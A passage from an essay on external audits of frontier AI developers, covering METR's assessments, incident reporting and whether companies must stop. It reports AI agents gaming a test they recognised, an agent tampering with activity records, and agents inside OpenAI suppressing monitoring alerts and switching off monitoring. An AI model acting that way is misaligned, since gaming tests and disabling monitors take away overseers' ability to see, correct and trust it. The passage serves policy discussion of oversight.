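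Auditing capacity is also a constraint, but a manageable one. An assessment like METR's takes 11 weeks, so one team could complete four a year, and two teams could cover the six companies in the accord. However, the results would soon be out of date. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, an annual audit leaves a long gap. Permanent auditors inside each company would shorten it. Amodei has proposed embedding outside evaluators and named METR as a suitable choice, and Altman supports giving evaluators the same access as employees.

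METR conducted both investigations at companies that had invited it in. They show that a small outside team can find important facts within weeks when a developer cooperates. They provide little evidence about what a team would find at a company with something to hide, and none about how many incidents audits have prevented. To estimate that number, researchers would need to compare similar developers with and without audits, as the Gujarat trial did with factories.

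### Objections and the duty to stop

Many people object that incident reports arrive after the harm. The Hugging Face case supports this objection, since California requires reports only after serious harm or deception. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly answers it by showing that an audit can give advance warning if the auditor examines capabilities as well as past failures. METR warned that research was accelerating before anyone had linked an accident to the acceleration, and the assessment appeared one week after METR finished gathering evidence.

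Audits and incident reports do little about developers who don't declare their models. Hugging Face detected its intruder without knowing who had built it, so victims can expose an undeclared model that attacks other people's systems. But no victim would report a model that stays inside a secret laboratory and improves its successor. Investigators enforcing a ban would also struggle to find that laboratory, although the ban would at least give them a legal reason to look.

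Another objection is that audits will become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. But the Hugging Face agents misbehaved even though they recognised the test, because they were trying to pass it. Wijk and colleagues also avoided part of the problem by studying records of what the agents had done, which can reveal behaviour that a planned test would miss. But agents can tamper with the records. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Auditors will need logs that the agents cannot access and a way to confirm that nothing is missing.

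The most serious objection to audits is that nobody has to stop when an auditor finds something alarming, though companies have sometimes chosen to. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after deciding the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic announced its training delay less than four weeks after METR's report. But the report may not have influenced that decision, because Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, while the assessment was still under way.

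Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading METR's findings, Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the Hugging Face report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish responded to the findings by promising a report on where the company stands under its policy. For now, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and an auditor who disagrees can say so publicly but cannot force the company to stop.
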